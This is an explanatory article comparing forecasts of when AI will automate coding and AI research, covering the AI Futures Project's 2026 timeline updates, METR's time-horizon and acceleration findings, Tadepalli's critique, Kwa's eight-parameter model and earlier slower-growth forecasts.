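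The new model's forecast still depended heavily on its growth rule. By default, each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before. When Kokotajlo removed this acceleration and left the other settings alone, the forecast date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Keeping growth exponential but cutting the doubling time to four months moved the date to 2030.

The AI 2027 scenario was set in 2027, but none of its authors had that year as their median forecast. Newspapers reported the December update as a delay to the scenario's prediction, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026) put the delay at about three years. Kokotajlo told readers at the time that the group's forecasts "were longer than 2027 when we published" and had since become a bit longer.

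Three months later, the dates moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. METR's revised tasks had shown faster growth, and new models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, after Opus 4.6 impressed him.

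We can separate the effects of the two changes with a simple exponential that starts from Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon of 70 minutes. Reaching a horizon of three working years takes 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at the old pace and 49 at the new one. Lowering the target to one working year saves another 6 months. Most of Kokotajlo's revision therefore probably came from the faster growth estimate, which rested on new data, and the rest came from a judgement about how long a time horizon is needed.

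By then the time horizon was becoming less useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead added two other ways of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, partly because people disagreed so much about whether horizon growth would accelerate. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

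An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simplest version of their method extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

waiting time = 5 · log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Starting from August 2026, that gives a date of about May 2028. Only 4.2 doublings remain, compared with more than ten between Opus 4.6's 80% horizon and a working year, so the result depends less on how growth accelerates and more on the starting level. Internal Anthropic surveys had put uplift at 4 and suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months. With those figures, the automated coder would arrive around June 2027.

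Kokotajlo became slightly more confident when he noticed that the three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weak evidence for that date, since he had chosen the settings for all three.

### The November revision

The largest change in views came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From METR's report, they calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of this. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all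 cognitive tasks before 2028.

They reached the 2027 date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Growth assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July to September 2027 | The recent pace continues without speeding up |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 | The recent trend continues |
| Research speed-up per ECI point | July to December 2027 | The gain per point keeps rising |
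| Productivity reported by staff | Mid-2028 | Exponential growth |
| AI Futures Model, matched to METR's estimate | February 2027 | AI keeps speeding up research |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of each other despite different growth assumptions, as we would expect for a nearby target. The date in the first row requires no further acceleration. Errors in estimating the present level of AI, or how much skill a superhuman researcher needs, would therefore affect the forecast more than errors in the shape of the curve.

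The February date is the least secure. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Very few simulations met this condition, so the forecast comes from unusual combinations of settings. If the model's structure is wrong, those combinations may have matched METR's estimate for the wrong reasons. The dates became later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Lifland and colleagues say they have not established why their model failed to predict the acceleration.

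Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who had checked METR's result and found it convincing, soon reconsidered what it implied. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more compute for experiments as AI made them more productive. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. In a model Tadepalli borrows from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up progress 1.24-fold even if AI helped no more than before.

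Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers several times as productive. In the same model, a sevenfold gain would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues rather than go back from the latest models to GPT-5.2. That implies a gain of about 1.3-fold, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. The comparison is imperfect because it covers a different company and GPT-5.2 was itself useful, but it shows how much the forecast depends on a productivity gain that nobody has measured well.

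Predicting that automated AI research will lead to expertise in all other fields requires a separate assumption. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research. Anyone who expected a lack of data to stall progress in other fields has no reason to change their mind because of METR's report.

Other observers changed their forecasts in the same direction as the AI Futures Project, but by less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that many premises of these forecasts remain hotly contested.

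### Kwa's simpler model

Forecasts can be early without any super-exponential growth. The AI Futures Project's December model had 33 parameters, and METR's Thomas Kwa found that one of them, which sets how quickly horizon doublings get easier, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa proposed a model with eight parameters that does not use time horizons. It has two equations:

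dA/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v·(ln(C·A) − ln E)))

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so they get twice as much done when f is 50% and a hundred times as much when f is 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly that share rises afterwards.

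Kwa made three assumptions that push the date later: time horizons don't accelerate by themselves, AI approaches full automation without reaching it, and faster progress on one task can't make up for slow progress on another. AI could do an estimated 25–50% of the tasks in January 2026. In Kwa's forecast, compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, when growth in both compute and the number of researchers slows.

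Values from the middle of Kwa's ranges show roughly where the date comes from. Raising f from 37.5% to 99% takes about 6.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. At the starting pace, algorithms improve 5x a year and compute grows 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the increase in f would take 5.7 years and end in autumn 2031. The full model's median is 2032, so the later slowdown in compute and staff growth and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas slightly outweigh the extra speed from automation.

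The result is fairly stable. Even if β is 0.9, close to the top of Kwa's range, the median moves only to 2034. A date after 2036 requires both a high β and a slow rise in automation. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That is a strong claim to base on a model that took about 15 hours to build and whose settings Kwa describes as educated guesses.

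Events since February fit the model's productivity forecast better than its forecast of algorithmic progress. With the same middle values, AI could do about 56% of research tasks by November 2026, which would make people 2.3 times as productive. This is consistent with Kwa's later estimate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. But labour has a small exponent in the model, so a 2.3-fold productivity gain speeds up algorithmic progress only about 1.2-fold. A 1.7-fold speed-up would require about a 12-fold productivity gain. Anthropic's staff did report a gain that large, but METR gave their answers little weight. Either Kwa's model understates how much extra labour helps, or something other than AI caused more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR believes.

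### Forecasts of slower growth

Earlier models gave later dates largely because they assumed slower growth in their inputs. Kokotajlo and colleagues review several of them. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and arrived at a median of 2050 for AI that transforms the economy. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040 for human-level AI. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and updating only those growth rates in his model gives a date about a decade earlier, in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

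Expecting slow progress has also led to poor short-term forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

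The most optimistic company forecasts still look too early. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. Early 2027 is now weeks away, and even the fastest of the November methods gives February as the earliest date for a superhuman AI researcher.

The best current evidence for slower growth comes from OpenAI's and Google's internal records of real programming work. Naam compares these records with AI 2027's curve and finds them far below it. AI 2027's target was a system that could replace programmers, so the records are a more direct check than benchmark scores. They support a later start or a longer period of growth, but they cover less than a year, which is too short to establish a doubling time.

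A slowdown in compute growth would affect the dates differently, because it would come later. Suppose the horizon in the opening example doubles every four months until January 2028 and every eight months after that. The one-month target still arrives in July 2027, before the slowdown. The one-year target moves from September 2028 to May 2029, and the ten-year target from October 2029 to July 2031.
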